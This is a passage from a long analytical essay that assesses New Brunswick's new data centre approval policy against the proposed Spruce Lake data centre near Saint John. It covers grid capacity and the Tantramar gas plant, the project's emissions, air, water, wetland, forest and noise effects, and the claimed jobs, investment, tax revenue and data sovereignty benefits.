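Neither figure comes with a list of projects, so it is unclear whether they include Spruce Lake. If they do, the remaining requests come to between 700 and 750 MW; otherwise the total is as high as 1,150 MW, about 38% of the peak. It is also unclear whether the figures include the second data centre proposed in Saint John, which Global News' *2nd potential AI data centre worries Saint John residents* described as raising new questions for people already fighting the first. The government could clarify both points in a sentence without publishing anything commercially sensitive.

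Many of the requested projects will probably never be built. Developers often ask for power in several places before choosing one, and some never find the money or a tenant. But even the Spruce Lake project alone would be hard to supply, because NB Power already expects to run short. NB Power (2025) said its long-term plan had identified a potential shortfall in generating capacity, which it blamed on unprecedented population growth. It was also worried about cold days with too little wind or sunshine for renewable power. The plan had placed the shortfall in the 2030s, but by July 2025 the utility expected it as early as 2028.

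The utility was still giving that date a year later. In June 2026 its chief executive, Lori Clark, told a legislative committee that a new gas plant was the best way to avoid blackouts within two years, according to *N.B. gas plant needed to avoid blackouts by 2028, utility executive says* (Ridder, 2026). CHCO-TV reports that the Spruce Lake data centre is also due to start operating in 2028. The project would therefore begin drawing power in about the same year that NB Power expects to run short of power.

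When a utility runs short of power on a cold day, it first tries to buy from its neighbours. This often works, but the same cold weather raises demand in Quebec, Nova Scotia and New England. If the utility still needs power, it asks large customers to cut back, and as a last resort it disconnects one area after another for an hour or two at a time. Even a short disconnection in January is serious for a household that heats with electricity.

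Ridder reported that John Williamson, a federal MP who opposes the project, warned in an open letter that it could overwhelm the grid. NB Power's own forecasts support his concern about capacity, at least until the utility adds a plant. Supporters can reply that the grid could have more capacity by 2028, since NB Power has a 500 MW plant on the way and would not have to connect the data centre until the plant was ready. The new policy also lets ministers act directly on Williamson's concern, because a project that makes the supply less reliable is not supposed to be approved.

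His claim that nearby residents would pay higher rates is less certain. Rates would rise if the project resembled the second case in the example and fall if it resembled the first, and the letter alone is not enough to tell which. Any increase would also affect people hundreds of kilometres away in Edmundston or Miramichi, because NB Power spreads its costs across customers throughout the province. One of the project's opponents told CHCO-TV that its effect on ratepayers was unclear, which seems right for now.

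### The dispute over the Tantramar gas plant

The plant NB Power is counting on would be in Centre Village, a hamlet in the municipality of Tantramar, in southeastern New Brunswick. NB Power calls it the Renewables Integration and Grid Security (RIGS) project. In July 2025, the utility announced the project as its first addition of firm capacity (power it can call on in any weather) in more than two decades. According to Nurse's critical essay *New Brunswick's Energy Contradictions* (2026), ProEnergy, a Missouri company, would build, own and operate the plant.

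The plant would have ten turbines made from refurbished jet engines (Sturgeon, *N.B. gives conditional approval for natural gas plant*, 2026). These turbines start quickly, which suits a plant meant for cold evenings and windless days. It would run mainly on gas from the United States but could switch to diesel (The Canadian Press, *New Brunswick Greenlights 500-MW Tantramar Gas Plant, Subject to Conditions*, 2026). Switching helps in winter, when homes and power plants compete for the same gas. Environmental groups see the plant as deepening the province's dependence on fossil fuels.

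The Energy and Utilities Board approved the plant on 28 May 2026. The provincial government gave conditional approval in late August, according to The Canadian Press' *New Brunswick gives green light for 500 MW gas plant* (2026). Sturgeon reports that the government attached 45 conditions, seven of which ProEnergy must meet before it starts building and five more before it starts operating. The August approval left little time for a plant that NB Power wants by 2028.

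In a scathing 2026 report, the province's auditor general also said NB Power had made poor choices as it moved ahead with the project. Clark replied that the utility had changed its usual approval methods to speed the project up and had acted in its customers' best interests. Both may be right, since a utility in a hurry can make an expensive choice for good reasons. NB Power will be in a hurry again if it has to find power for several data centres at once, and the policy's test depends on the quality of the utility's cost estimates.

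The Tantramar gas plant became part of the argument over Spruce Lake in November 2025. Nathan Ough, the chief executive of VoltaGrid, said that the companies expected to use 190 MW from NB Power, compared with 200 MW in more recent reports. CBC News' *Proposed data centre would need almost half of Tantramar gas plant’s power* reported that the data centre would take the equivalent of almost half of what NB Power would get from Tantramar. (The current request is 40% of the plant's full 500 MW.) David Coon, the leader of the provincial Green Party, called the number "huge".

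Critics can reasonably conclude from this that the data centre needs the gas plant, and that Tantramar would host a power station partly to benefit a private company in Saint John. The companies deny any link between the two projects.

The dates mostly support the companies' account. NB Power invited proposals for a new plant in 2024 and announced the winner in July 2025, three months before the public heard about the data centre. The dates aren't conclusive, because The Narwhal found that provincial officials had been discussing a data centre for the industrial park long before residents knew. NB Power's stated reasons for the plant are better evidence, because population growth and cold, windless days would threaten the supply even if nobody had proposed a data centre.

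However, even if NB Power planned the plant for other reasons, it may be unable to serve the data centre without it. If existing customers will need all 500 MW by 2028, the data centre's developers should have to say where another 200 MW will come from. If existing customers will need only 300 MW, the data centre can have the rest but should pay for 40% of the plant. Officials should avoid treating the plant as already paid for and charging the data centre only for fuel and lines. The project would then look like the first case in the example and easily pass the ratepayer test, but NB Power would have used up its new reserve and would need to build again sooner, at its other customers' expense.

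ProEnergy's ownership does not remove this risk. NB Power would not carry the construction debt, but a company that builds a plant for one buyer normally wants a long contract with fixed payments. Under such a contract, ratepayers would owe those payments whether or not the data centre stayed.

### No limit on size or number

Nick Tsergas, the founder of StopTheDataCentre.ca, objected that the policy sets no size limits. Officials would have to assess a proposal for a 1,000 MW data centre under the same requirements as one for 10 MW. The policy also appears not to limit the number of data centres, although the government was planning a cap in the summer, as Davis reported.

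The government responds that it will refuse any project that fails the requirements. This is a fair reply for a single enormous project. A 1,000 MW data centre would equal a third of the winter peak, and NB Power seems very unlikely to certify that the supply would stay reliable unless the developer brought most of its own power. Size is also a poor measure of harm. A 300 MW data centre that shuts down during cold snaps could strain the system less than a 50 MW one that never does.

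The reply is weaker for many medium-sized projects. A limit of 100 MW per site would still allow ten sites of 90 MW each, together as much as NB Power's applicants are asking for now. The five requirements have a similar weakness if officials apply them to one project at a time. The first applicant may fit within the spare capacity and show a benefit, and the second may too if NB Power does its study before the first has started drawing power. Even if each approval is correct on its own, the projects together could force the utility to build a plant that none of them is paying for.

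A limit on the combined demand of all data centres would deal with this directly. The government could announce that NB Power has, say, 250 MW available for data centres until 2032 and let developers compete for it by offering better terms. Ratepayers would then get some of the value of the scarce power, whereas a queue gives it to whoever applied first. The government could raise the limit whenever NB Power added capacity, and it could exempt data centres that supply their own electricity. Some other provinces lean towards self-supply. Saskatchewan now says that new data centres must supply their own power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Saskatchewan says new data centres must be Canadian owned* (2026), and the Government of Ontario (2026) plans to examine on-site generation and full cost recovery before it lets large ones connect. Spruce Lake would supply just under half of the power it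 needs, so it would only partly meet a rule like Saskatchewan's.

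## Judging the effect on air, water and land

The policy's environmental requirement covers greenhouse gas emissions, air, water, land and local infrastructure. EconoTimes mentions no numerical limit for any of them. The developer has to show that a project meets the requirement, so a missing study should count against the project even if nobody has shown that the project would do harm.

Most of the evidence on Spruce Lake comes from the document that Beacon and VoltaGrid registered for the provincial EIA. In a thread on SkyscraperPage, an online forum about construction, adamuptownsj and bingun (2026) discuss the document and quote long passages from it. In a separate post, bingun copied some of the developers' answers to the provincial reviewers.

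### Greenhouse gases

The developers expect the generators and boilers on the site to release 755,187 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. (The unit converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) A short calculation shows whether this is plausible for a 190 MW gas plant that never stops:

*190 MW × 8,760 hours = 1,664,400 MWh a year*

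*755,187 tonnes ÷ 1,664,400 MWh = about 0.45 tonnes per MWh*

The developers' figure is credible. Burning natural gas releases roughly 0.18 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh of heat, so the plant would be turning about 40% of the heat into electricity, which is normal for gas engines. A coal plant emits about twice as much as this plant would per MWh of electricity, and the best gas plants, which use their exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, emit about 0.35 tonnes.

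The calculation assumes that the plant runs at full output all year. The developers now plan to run it around the clock, although in earlier scenarios it ran only part of the time. According to The Courier's *A growing footprint*, published by CHCO-TV, the site would need only 42 of its 50 engines at full load. The provincial reviewers put each engine at 4.5 MW, so 42 would produce 189 MW and all 50 could produce 225 MW. Running the spares as well would raise emissions by almost a fifth. It would also take the plant past the 200 MW threshold for a federal assessment. The plant stays below that threshold only if the spare engines don't count. A condition that capped the plant's output or annual emissions would at least prevent the extra emissions.

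The 755,187 tonnes do not include emissions from the 200 MW that the project would take from the grid. If nuclear or hydro stations supplied that power, the extra emissions would be close to zero. If gas plants like the one at Spruce Lake supplied it all year, they would emit about 790,000 tonnes, more than doubling the total. The real figure would fall in between, depending on which plants NB Power would run more to serve the data centre. Simply adding the 900,000 tonnes a year that The Narwhal reports for the planned Tantramar gas plant would be wrong, because that plant would serve other customers too.

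#### What the 6.6% means

In their filing, the developers calculate that the site's emissions would equal 6.6% of the province's 2023 total. The Narwhal describes this figure both as the project's share of provincial emissions and as an increase in them. It is an increase, because the 2023 total of about 11.5 million tonnes did not include the unbuilt plant. Adding the plant would bring the total to about 12.26 million tonnes, and the plant's share of that would be 6.2%.

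The plant's relative effect also depends on the year used for comparison. Statistics Canada (2025) found that emissions from New Brunswick's electricity industry fell by 24% in 2023, or 1.04 million tonnes. The Spruce Lake plant alone would cancel almost three-quarters of that fall. According to the Conservation Council of New Brunswick's *New Brunswick climate emissions climb in 2024 as new high-polluting projects loom*, the province's total then rose to about 12.8 million tonnes in 2024 as the Belledune power station burned nearly 50% more coal. The plant would add 5.9% to the 2024 total, a smaller percentage only because the province's emissions had risen.

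Comparing the Spruce Lake plant's emissions with the province's climate target is more useful. New Brunswick aims to emit no more than 10.7 million tonnes in 2030, 2.1 million tonnes less than in 2024. With the plant running, everyone else would have to cut nearly 2.9 million tonnes, over a third more, within about two years of the data centre's planned opening.

The developers acknowledge in the filing that the project would affect the 2030 and 2050 targets and that this effect will need to be managed. They also accept that the project needs a plan to reach net zero by 2050, when it would have to remove or offset any remaining emissions. They expect to comply with the performance standards for electricity generation, but such standards usually limit emissions per MWh, so an efficient plant can meet them and still be among the largest emitters in the province.

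#### Why the developers chose gas

Provincial reviewers asked the developers why they had not chosen a more efficient type of gas plant, solar panels with batteries, or a contract with a wind or solar company elsewhere on the grid. The developers replied that the data centre needs power 99.9% of the time and that its demand can jump by 200 MW almost instantly. The more efficient gas plants can raise their output by only about 1% a minute. The developers estimated that supplying a steady 200 MW from solar in Saint John would take 5,000 to 8,000 MW of panels, enough batteries to run for three to six days, and 80 to 130 square kilometres of land.

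These numbers are good evidence against running the site on solar power alone, but they are little help in judging a mixture, in which wind or solar power would replace some of the gas and the engines would cover the rest. In their reply, the developers also told the reviewers that swings of 200 MW would be very troublesome for any utility's grid, yet they want 200 MW from NB Power's grid. They should have to explain how they would keep that half of the demand steady.

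Lauren Armstrong, Beacon's vice-president of corporate affairs, told The Narwhal that the project would use high-efficiency generation and could add lower-carbon energy sources "as they become available". The calculation above suggests that the generation is reasonably efficient for engines. The statement about cleaner sources includes no date or quantity, so an official could not use it to reduce the figure of 755,187 tonnes.

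### Air quality near the site

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a plant releases it. But nitrogen oxides and fine particles harm the people who breathe them, so the damage they do depends on the height of the exhaust stacks, the wind and the distance to the nearest houses.

Ann Jamieson, a retired air quality consultant who had worked on permits for other data centres, told The Courier that the developers' air study was out of date. Her most serious complaint was that it left out the Coleson Cove generating station, a nearby oil-fired power plant. She said a proper study models existing air quality, then the new project's pollution, and then the two together, and that this one did not. The provincial government told her that no viable emissions data existed for Coleson Cove. But the station has to report to the federal pollutant inventory every year, and the data are online. The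 government's answer therefore looks weak, and the developers could rerun the model with the station included.

She also objected to the developers' use of AERMOD, which treats exhaust as a steady plume for each hour. She would have preferred CALPUFF, which follows separate puffs as the wind changes and has some advantages on a coast, where sea breezes can turn a plume around. But the US Environmental Protection Agency prefers AERMOD for distances up to 50 kilometres, and AERMOD can handle a second power station if the modeller enters its emissions. Leaving out Coleson Cove is a much bigger flaw than using AERMOD. Jamieson said she didn't know whether the two plants together would meet air quality standards, and did not claim that they would break them.

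The project's advertising is little help in judging its emissions. One contributor to the thread by adamuptownsj and bingun heard radio advertisements that promised a 98% reduction in harmful emissions, and asked what the reduction was relative to. Another guessed that the figure referred to nitrogen or sulphur oxides. A figure like that is possible for nitrogen oxides, because exhaust treatment can remove most of them from a gas engine. It can't apply to the site's carbon dioxide, which the developers expect to release in full.

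### Water for cooling

Many large data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, which has to be replaced constantly. Removing all the heat from a 390 MW data centre this way would take roughly five million cubic metres of water a year. The Spruce Lake project would instead use a closed loop, in which water circulates through sealed pipes and carries heat from the computers to radiators that release it to the outside air.

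The developers estimate that filling the system for the first time would take about 3,500 cubic metres from the city's industrial water supply, or 1.4 Olympic swimming pools. In the answers that bingun posted, they estimate that the system would lose 0.1% to 0.5% of its volume each year, so it would need 3.5 to 17.5 cubic metres of new water annually. The toilets would use more, at about 2,600 cubic metres a year if each of the 210 permanent staff used 50 litres a day at work for 250 days. Jamieson, who is critical of the air study, agrees that water use isn't a problem.

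The fill and the top-ups leave out the water used by staff, any water that power stations use to generate the grid's 200 MW, and the rain that would run off a large levelled site. They also measure only quantity. The loop would contain glycol (antifreeze), corrosion inhibitors and biocides, which kill microbes in the pipes. Ron Tremblay, the traditional Grand Chief of the Wolastoqey Grand Council, expressed concern at the June protest about water full of chemicals. Under normal operation the loop would discharge nothing, and the developers say a licensed contractor would take away whatever they drained for maintenance. However, a burst pipe could release the chemicals into the wetland that surrounds the site. The developers could deal with that risk fairly cheaply by installing leak detection and barriers that can hold a large spill.

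### Wetland and wells

The Narwhal reports that the Spruce Lake data centre project would fill roughly 27 hectares of wetland. Any project that affects two hectares or more of wetland must register for an EIA, according to the Government of New Brunswick's *Registered projects*. The data centre would therefore have needed a review even without its gas plant.

The developers' consultants appear to have studied 1,782.7 hectares, including a 500-metre buffer around the site, though the Courier reports that figure as the area the project is expected to take up. The consultants counted 182.2 hectares of wetland and 1,103.6 hectares of forest within 500 metres of the site. Filling 27 hectares would remove about 15% of that wetland, if the count includes the site itself.

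Wetlands soak up rain and release it slowly. Roxanne MacKinnon, executive director of the environmental group ACAP Saint John, told The Narwhal that building on wetlands already causes local flooding in the city. Drainage is therefore the most obvious question for the policy's test on local infrastructure. The developers expect only light traffic once the data centre opens, but the city might have to handle more storm water for as long as the site exists. Chris Watson, who lives in Lorneville, also worries about a saltmarsh beside his house that the province recognises as a significant wetland. Changes in freshwater flow from higher ground could affect the marsh even if no construction equipment goes near it.

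Some households in Lorneville depend on wells. In a 2025 email that residents obtained through an access-to-information request, Gerard Souma, a provincial engineer and hydrogeologist, warned that anyone whose well draws on the surficial aquifer should be concerned about the filling of 44 hectares of wetland. A surficial aquifer is the layer of water-bearing soil and gravel closest to the surface, and older wells often go no deeper. Less water may soak into the aquifer once fill and buildings cover a wetland.

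Souma's warning about filling 44 hectares of wetland concerned the planned expansion of the whole industrial park, not the data centre, so opponents can't simply apply it to a project that would fill 27. But the developers can't dismiss it either, because their site borders and partly overlaps the expansion area, and groundwater can flow between the two. Because of the overlap, adding 27 and 44 could count some of the wetland twice. Lorneville needs one study of how all the filling would affect its wells.

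The province has so far reviewed the two separately. It approved the expansion in August 2025 with more than 20 conditions (Allan, 2025, *Concerns raised over Spruce Lake Industrial Park environmental review*). Watson has asked the government to treat the Lorneville development as a single large project. This is sensible, at least for groundwater, flooding and air quality, where the combined effect can be unacceptable even if each separate effect is acceptable.

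### Old-growth forest

The developers' assessment puts the loss of old-growth forest at about 3.5 hectares and describes it as "long-term, irreversible". The wider forest's age became known mainly because Watson doubted an earlier assessment for the industrial park, which had described the forest behind his house as relatively low in value. He bought a coring tool, took thin samples from the largest trees and gave them to Ben Phillips, who runs a tree-ring laboratory at Mount Allison University.

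Phillips was sceptical at first, since only about half a percent of New Brunswick's forest is old growth. Then he counted 388 rings in the oldest sample. A tree needs more than 12 years to grow to the height at which Watson drilled, so this one was probably over 400 years old. Others were more than 300 years old, and many were over 200. Phillips concluded that the mix of ages was typical of old growth and that the forest was probably the third-oldest in the province.

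Watson chose the largest trees, so his samples can't give the average age of the forest. They are still good evidence that very old trees grow there, but they don't prove that the data centre would destroy the oldest ones. The Narwhal reports that the project would spare some of them. Phillips said that the province has no policy to protect old growth. The data centre policy doesn't protect it either, since it only requires a developer to address the loss.

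Jamieson questioned whether the developers had counted the carbon that wetlands and forest store. Any omission would matter less than the engines' emissions. If all 27 hectares held peat a metre deep, and all of it eventually decomposed, it would release about 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than the gas plant would emit in a month.

### Noise

Watson has asked the province for rules on the low-frequency hum that a data centre gives off day and night. The government would have some basis for them, because its *Guidelines for GHG management for large emitters in NB* includes sound and vibration in its definition of a contaminant. But neither The Courier nor The Narwhal gives a measured or modelled noise level for Spruce Lake, and without one there is no way to judge whether the noise would keep people awake.

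The design gives some reason for concern about noise. Forty-two identical engines are about 16 decibels louder than one, and most people hear an increase of 10 decibels as a doubling of loudness. The radiators that save so much water need fans, which add to the noise. Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Watson says that the land rezoned for heavy industry comes within 150 metres of most homes in Lorneville, although the engines could be much further from the homes.

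A useful noise study would measure the existing sound at the nearest homes on a quiet night and predict the level there with every engine and fan running. It would also report low frequencies separately. The usual decibel scale for environmental noise gives them little weight because human ears are less sensitive to them, but they pass through walls more easily than high-pitched sound. A minimum distance from homes, which Alberta uses, is simpler to check but doesn't account for how loud the equipment is.

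### What developers can repair

Armstrong told The Narwhal that Beacon's approach to the wetlands is to "minimize the footprint, avoid the most sensitive areas and manage remaining effects". That is the right order, because avoiding damage is usually more reliable than repairing it. Beacon could show that it has followed this order by publishing the layouts it rejected and how much wetland and old growth each would have destroyed.

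Mitigation, meaning changes that reduce the harm, works well for noise and local air pollution. A developer can enclose the engines, install quieter fans and treat the exhaust. It works less well for carbon dioxide, which is expensive to capture from small engines, so the main way to cut those emissions is to burn less gas.

A developer can also pay for offsets, which are cuts in emissions somewhere else. It is hard to prove that such a cut would not have happened anyway. Even a real cut in Manitoba, which would in principle make up for the same amount emitted in Saint John, would not lower New Brunswick's own 2030 total. Wetland compensation has a similar weakness. A developer could restore 54 hectares elsewhere, twice the area it filled, and create excellent bird habitat without returning any water to a well in Lorneville. For old growth, no offset works on a human timescale, because a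 spruce planted in 2028 would not reach the age of Watson's oldest tree until after 2400.

Monitoring can show when a developer has to act. For wells, someone needs to record water levels and quality for at least a year before construction begins, or nobody will be able to prove later what changed. The approval should specify what the developer must do if the water level in a well drops by a given amount, such as pay for a deeper well or a connection to city water.

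Officials will have to decide what counts as a failure. The table lists suggested evidence that should be enough to refuse a project, or at least send it back for changes.

| Effect | Evidence of failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | No plan with dated cuts, or a plan that depends on unspecified future fuels | An annual cap on emissions; cleaner power under contract |
| Local air | Pollution above the standards once the model includes neighbouring plants | Better exhaust treatment; fewer engines |
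| Cooling water | No means of containing a large leak of treated water | Barriers and leak detection |
| Wells | A predicted fall in water levels with no replacement supply | Less filling; a connection to city water |
| Old-growth forest | Clearing that a workable alternative layout would avoid | A different layout |
| Noise | No forecast for the nearest homes, or one that exceeds a stated night-time limit | Enclosures, quieter fans or a greater distance |

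Spruce Lake would not pass on the evidence described here. The water supply looks fine, but the air study needs to include Coleson Cove, the wells need a combined groundwater study, and the emissions need a more specific plan than Armstrong's statement. bingun noted that the developers had answered many of the reviewers' questions by promising to reply later, and those replies could still fill most of the gaps. The net-zero plan is the hardest to supply, and the government should insist on seeing it before approving the project, because it would have much less leverage once the engines were running.

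## Judging the economic benefit and the developer's soundness

The policy's economic criteria are investment, jobs, workforce training, research, and opportunities for local and First Nations businesses. The developer must also show that the project is technically and financially sound. EconoTimes' account gives no rule for weighing a large tax payment against a small number of jobs.

Luke Randall, the minister responsible for Opportunities New Brunswick, the province's business development agency, presented much of the government's case during the June debate on a moratorium. NB Media Co-op reported that he described hyperscale data centres as a way into a new global industry. Saint John has some reason to want a new industry, because its refinery sells mostly to the United States and, The Narwhal notes, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce calls the city the most tariff-exposed in the country.

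However, Randall's agency helped recruit the project. In October 2024 one of its officials emailed a possible investor, whose name is blacked out in the released copy, to suggest Lorneville as a location. In 2025 the agency pressed NB Power for an answer on Beacon's request for electricity. Because of this role, someone outside the agency should do the economic assessment, even though its staff probably know the project better than anyone else in government.

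### The 1,200 jobs

Billboards and bus ads in Saint John promised 1,200 jobs. According to The Narwhal, most of these are in construction, and the total also includes indirect jobs at the project's suppliers. Beacon expects only 210 permanent jobs. If the 1,200 includes those, the other 990 are construction and indirect jobs, but the article doesn't give the split. Baxtel's *Beacon*, a profile in an industry directory, lists about 1,300 jobs for construction alone.

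Construction jobs count as a benefit, but adding them to permanent jobs is misleading because they are temporary. Comparing years of work is fairer. If 1,000 construction workers each spent two years on the site, they would do 2,000 years of work, and the 210 permanent staff would pass that total in their tenth year. If the data centre closed after five years, the permanent staff would have done only 1,050 years of work.

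The permanent jobs come to about 0.54 per megawatt. Two other projections are higher. Beacon expects up to 300 operating jobs at its proposed project in Parkland County, which would have 400 MW of its own generation, according to the Alberta news site Big West Country. The consulting firm KPMG modelled a typical 100 MW data centre in Quebec and projected 126 direct jobs, according to a document on file with the province's energy regulator, the Régie de l’énergie (2026).

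| Project | Size | Permanent or direct jobs | Jobs per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce Lake | 390 MW | 210 | 0.54 |
| Beacon's Parkland County proposal | 400 MW | up to 300 | up to 0.75 |
| KPMG's typical Quebec data centre | 100 MW | 126 | 1.26 |

The gap suggests that 210 is not inflated, but it doesn't prove that Beacon would run Spruce Lake with too few people. KPMG based its model partly on data centres that rent space to many companies, which tend to need more staff than a building with one large tenant. All three figures are forecasts, though, and payroll records from a hyperscale centre that has been open for several years would be much better evidence. The government could ask Beacon's eventual customer for such records from its existing sites.

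Opponents consider 210 permanent jobs far too few. The petition *Stop the Lorneville Data Centre and Gas Plant* objects that the site would provide about one permanent job per acre. In the SkyscraperPage thread by adamuptownsj and bingun, one defender of the project replied that the province shouldn't turn down important industries over a job count. That is reasonable if the project benefits the province in some other way. At an assumed average salary of $90,000, the permanent payroll would be about $19 million a year. This is slightly less than the $21 million that other customers lose each year in the earlier example where NB Power has to build new winter capacity.

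In KPMG's model, a 100 MW data centre adds $87.6 million to Quebec's economy, of which $22.9 million is wages. Most of the other 74% would normally go to the owners of the businesses involved, as profit and to cover wear on their equipment. Beacon is based in Calgary and VoltaGrid in Texas, so much of the equivalent money from Spruce Lake could leave New Brunswick.

Neither The Narwhal's report nor the passages of the environmental filing quoted in the thread contain a commitment on training, research or First Nations contracts. Kathryn Lockhart of the McKenna Institute wants more infrastructure for the province's AI talent, but a researcher in Fredericton gains nothing from computers in Saint John that a company elsewhere has rented in full. Beacon could address Lockhart's point by reserving some capacity for local universities and start-ups, since even 1% would be 3.9 MW.

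### The two cost figures

The Narwhal put the project's cost at $2 billion in about June 2026. Local advertising used the same figure, and Baxtel gives it as a maximum. By 19 November, EconoTimes was citing a Global News estimate of $6 billion. Neither article breaks its figure down. The project's size stayed at about 390 MW, so an expansion doesn't explain the difference.

In the Quebec document, the 100 MW data centre costs $1.1 billion without servers. At that rate, one the size of Spruce Lake (390 MW) would cost about $4.3 billion. Spruce Lake's $2 billion works out to $5.1 million per megawatt. That is close to the $5.7 million per megawatt for Bell Canada's data centre near Regina, which costs $1.7 billion and will use 300 MW, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM. Both totals probably leave out most or all of the computers, which the tenant often buys.

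The $6 billion could include some of the computers, but hardly all of them. A rack of AI servers that draws about 130 kilowatts has sold for roughly US$3 million, so 300 MW of them would cost around US$7 billion.

The companies' published estimates do not separate local spending from imports. If the extra $4 billion is all for computers, at least two-thirds of the $6 billion would go abroad, because nobody makes AI servers in New Brunswick. Some of the original $2 billion would also pay for imported engines, transformers and cooling equipment. Imported equipment counts as investment but adds almost nothing to the province's output, because economists subtract imports when calculating output. A developer could therefore triple its reported investment by ordering more chips, without hiring more electricians in Saint John. To apply this criterion sensibly, officials would need to know how much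 the developer expects to spend with New Brunswick suppliers.

### Property tax

Property tax could well be the largest lasting benefit from a business with few workers and expensive buildings. The provincial reviewers asked the developers for the assessed value of the finished project and the annual tax it would bring the municipality. In the reply that bingun posted, the developers said they couldn't give either figure because the province does the assessment. They also said they knew of no exemptions or incentives under consideration.

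This answer is weak, because a company that plans to spend billions of dollars has surely estimated its tax bill and could have given a range. Beacon did commission a study of the matter, which Global News' *Proposed Saint John data centre could generate tax windfall, critics unconvinced* (2026) covers. A developer-funded study isn't necessarily wrong, but the government should check its assumptions before relying on it.

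The most important assumption is how much of the project is taxable. New Brunswick taxes land and buildings but generally leaves machinery out of the assessment, so billions of dollars' worth of chips might add nothing to the assessed value. At an assumed city rate of $2.50 per $100, Saint John would receive $7.5 million a year if the project were assessed at $300 million, and $25 million if it were assessed at $1 billion. The province would also collect its own tax on non-residential property.

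bingun, who follows the project closely, complained that its advertising emphasizes the $2 billion instead of telling people whether their taxes would fall or how much more the city could spend on roads. Those are good questions for officials too. The city would also have costs to set against the revenue, such as extra drainage.

### Subsidies and cheap land

River Valley Sun reported that the draft policy barred subsidies and cheap land deals unless another government policy allowed them. EconoTimes does not make clear whether the final policy kept this rule, and the government should clarify that. Without the rule, a project could pass the economic test partly because of jobs that taxpayers had paid for.

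Even a strict version of the rule would leave gaps. The rule covered departments and agencies, which might not include the city or the body that manages its industrial parks. A sale at fair market value can also lose money if the public spent more on clearing and levelling the site than any buyer would pay for it. The city and a provincial corporation have been working to turn forest and wetland into land ready for industry. The data centre site partly overlaps that land, so the government should publish what it spent there and what Beacon pays.

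The rule wouldn't stop Ottawa from subsidizing the project, and Beacon has asked federal departments for support. In January 2026 the federal government invited proposals for "sovereign" AI data centres of more than 100 MW. Successful applicants may sign a memorandum of understanding with Ottawa to explore government support, but the law firm Torys found few details about what that support would be (*Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres*, 2026). Spruce Lake is large enough to qualify, but a project that depends on a federal contribution isn't financially sound until Ottawa has agreed to pay it.

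### Whether the companies can build and run it

The policy's soundness test could do a lot of good, because an abandoned project would also harm people other than the developer. If the data centre were abandoned half-built, it would leave 27 hectares of filled wetland and almost no tax revenue. Officials could look for five kinds of evidence of soundness.

| Evidence | Why it matters | What is public about Spruce Lake |
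|---|---|---|
| A signed customer | Its rent repays the loans | No customer announced when The Narwhal reported in mid-2026 |
| Committed financing | Without it, building may stop halfway | No lender named in The Narwhal's report |
| Equipment orders | Engines and transformers can take years to arrive | A design with 50 engines; no orders in the quoted parts of the filing |
| Experience | A first project is riskier | VoltaGrid generates power from gas; Beacon has proposed several data centres |
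| Money for closure | Someone must remove the engines and make the site safe | No fund in the quoted parts of the filing |

The public evidence shows that the companies have partly covered only one of the five items, experience, and VoltaGrid's case is stronger than Beacon's. They may have shown officials more in confidence. According to Baxtel, the venture capital firm Nadia Partners launched Beacon to develop data centres. Beacon's projects in Alberta and Alabama are proposals, like this one.

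The missing customer affects almost every other test. As bingun pointed out, the customer's business determines whether the site's power use is steady or varies during the day. The customer would also decide whether the computers could pause in a cold snap, and perhaps how many people work there. The developers told the provincial reviewers that their gas engines suit "the specific end use case", so they seem to have a particular kind of customer in mind.

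It would be unfair to demand a signed customer at the start. Few companies will rent a data centre that has no promise of electricity, and Opportunities New Brunswick told NB Power in 2025 that Beacon couldn't commit to anything without a path to getting power. But NB Power shouldn't reserve 200 MW for a building with no tenant. The government could address both problems by approving the project on the condition that Beacon produce a signed lease and committed financing within, say, 12 months. If it didn't, the approval would lapse and the power would go to someone else.

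The schedule also needs to be rechecked. In the April filing, the developers planned to start preparing the site in the third quarter of 2026 and to open in the second quarter of 2028, but the provincial review was still under way that November. They also promised to avoid clearing vegetation between mid-April and late August where feasible, to protect nesting birds. If approval came after mid-April 2027, keeping that promise would delay clearing until late August and leave well under a year for construction. Baxtel reports that a court heard the residents' challenge to the rezoning in September 2026, and a cautious lender would probably want to see the ruling before lending.

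### Data sovereignty

Randall told the legislature that storing Canadian data within the country was a necessary and strategic step. "Data sovereignty" has at least three meanings, and storage within the country is the easiest to achieve, since it requires only that the computers holding the data be in Canada. A stricter definition also requires a Canadian owner, and the strictest requires that no foreign government can use its own laws to obtain the data.

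Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities with a warrant can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in another country. If an American cloud company rented Spruce Lake, in Saint John, US authorities could use such a warrant to obtain Canadian medical records stored there. Beacon's Canadian ownership wouldn't prevent this, because a landlord normally has no control over its tenant's data. As the power supplier, VoltaGrid normally wouldn't control the data either, so its American ownership matters less than it seems.

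The draft policy gave priority to projects that fit provincial and national aims, including data sovereignty, but did not specify which kind of sovereignty. EconoTimes' account of the November version doesn't mention data sovereignty, so the policy apparently requires none of the three kinds. Saskatchewan, by contrast, prefers partners with Canadian owners and headquarters, according to *Shaping Data Centre Development* by the law firm Blakes.

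A data centre in Saint John also might not hold any Canadian data. A foreign company could use the whole site to train a model on text from around the world and sell the result to customers in Europe. Randall also argued, correctly, that businesses need digital technology to compete, but a firm in Moncton can already rent computing power from Montreal or Toronto over the internet. The sovereignty argument would be much stronger if Beacon named a Canadian customer, or signed a contract that reserved part of the site for Canadian public bodies and kept their data under Canadian control.

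## Judging the engagement with communities and First Nations

According to EconoTimes, the policy also requires developers to engage meaningfully with communities and First Nations throughout a project's development, and binding agreements should support the developers' commitments. The September draft went slightly further on openness. River Valley Sun reported that it made transparency and accountability "key considerations" in approving projects, but neither word appears in EconoTimes' account of the final version.

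"Meaningful" engagement is hard to judge because a developer could hold ten meetings and change nothing. Better evidence would be a change to the plans that someone in the community asked for, or a written explanation of why the developer couldn't make it. Timing also matters, because a company that has already chosen its site, power source and layout has little left to discuss.

### Whether a community could stop a project

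The planned changes to the Local Governance Act would let local governments and rural districts assess projects and negotiate benefits. Based on the wording reported so far, Nick Tsergas is right to doubt that a community could use these powers to stop a project, because ministers could still approve a data centre that a council had judged unsuitable.

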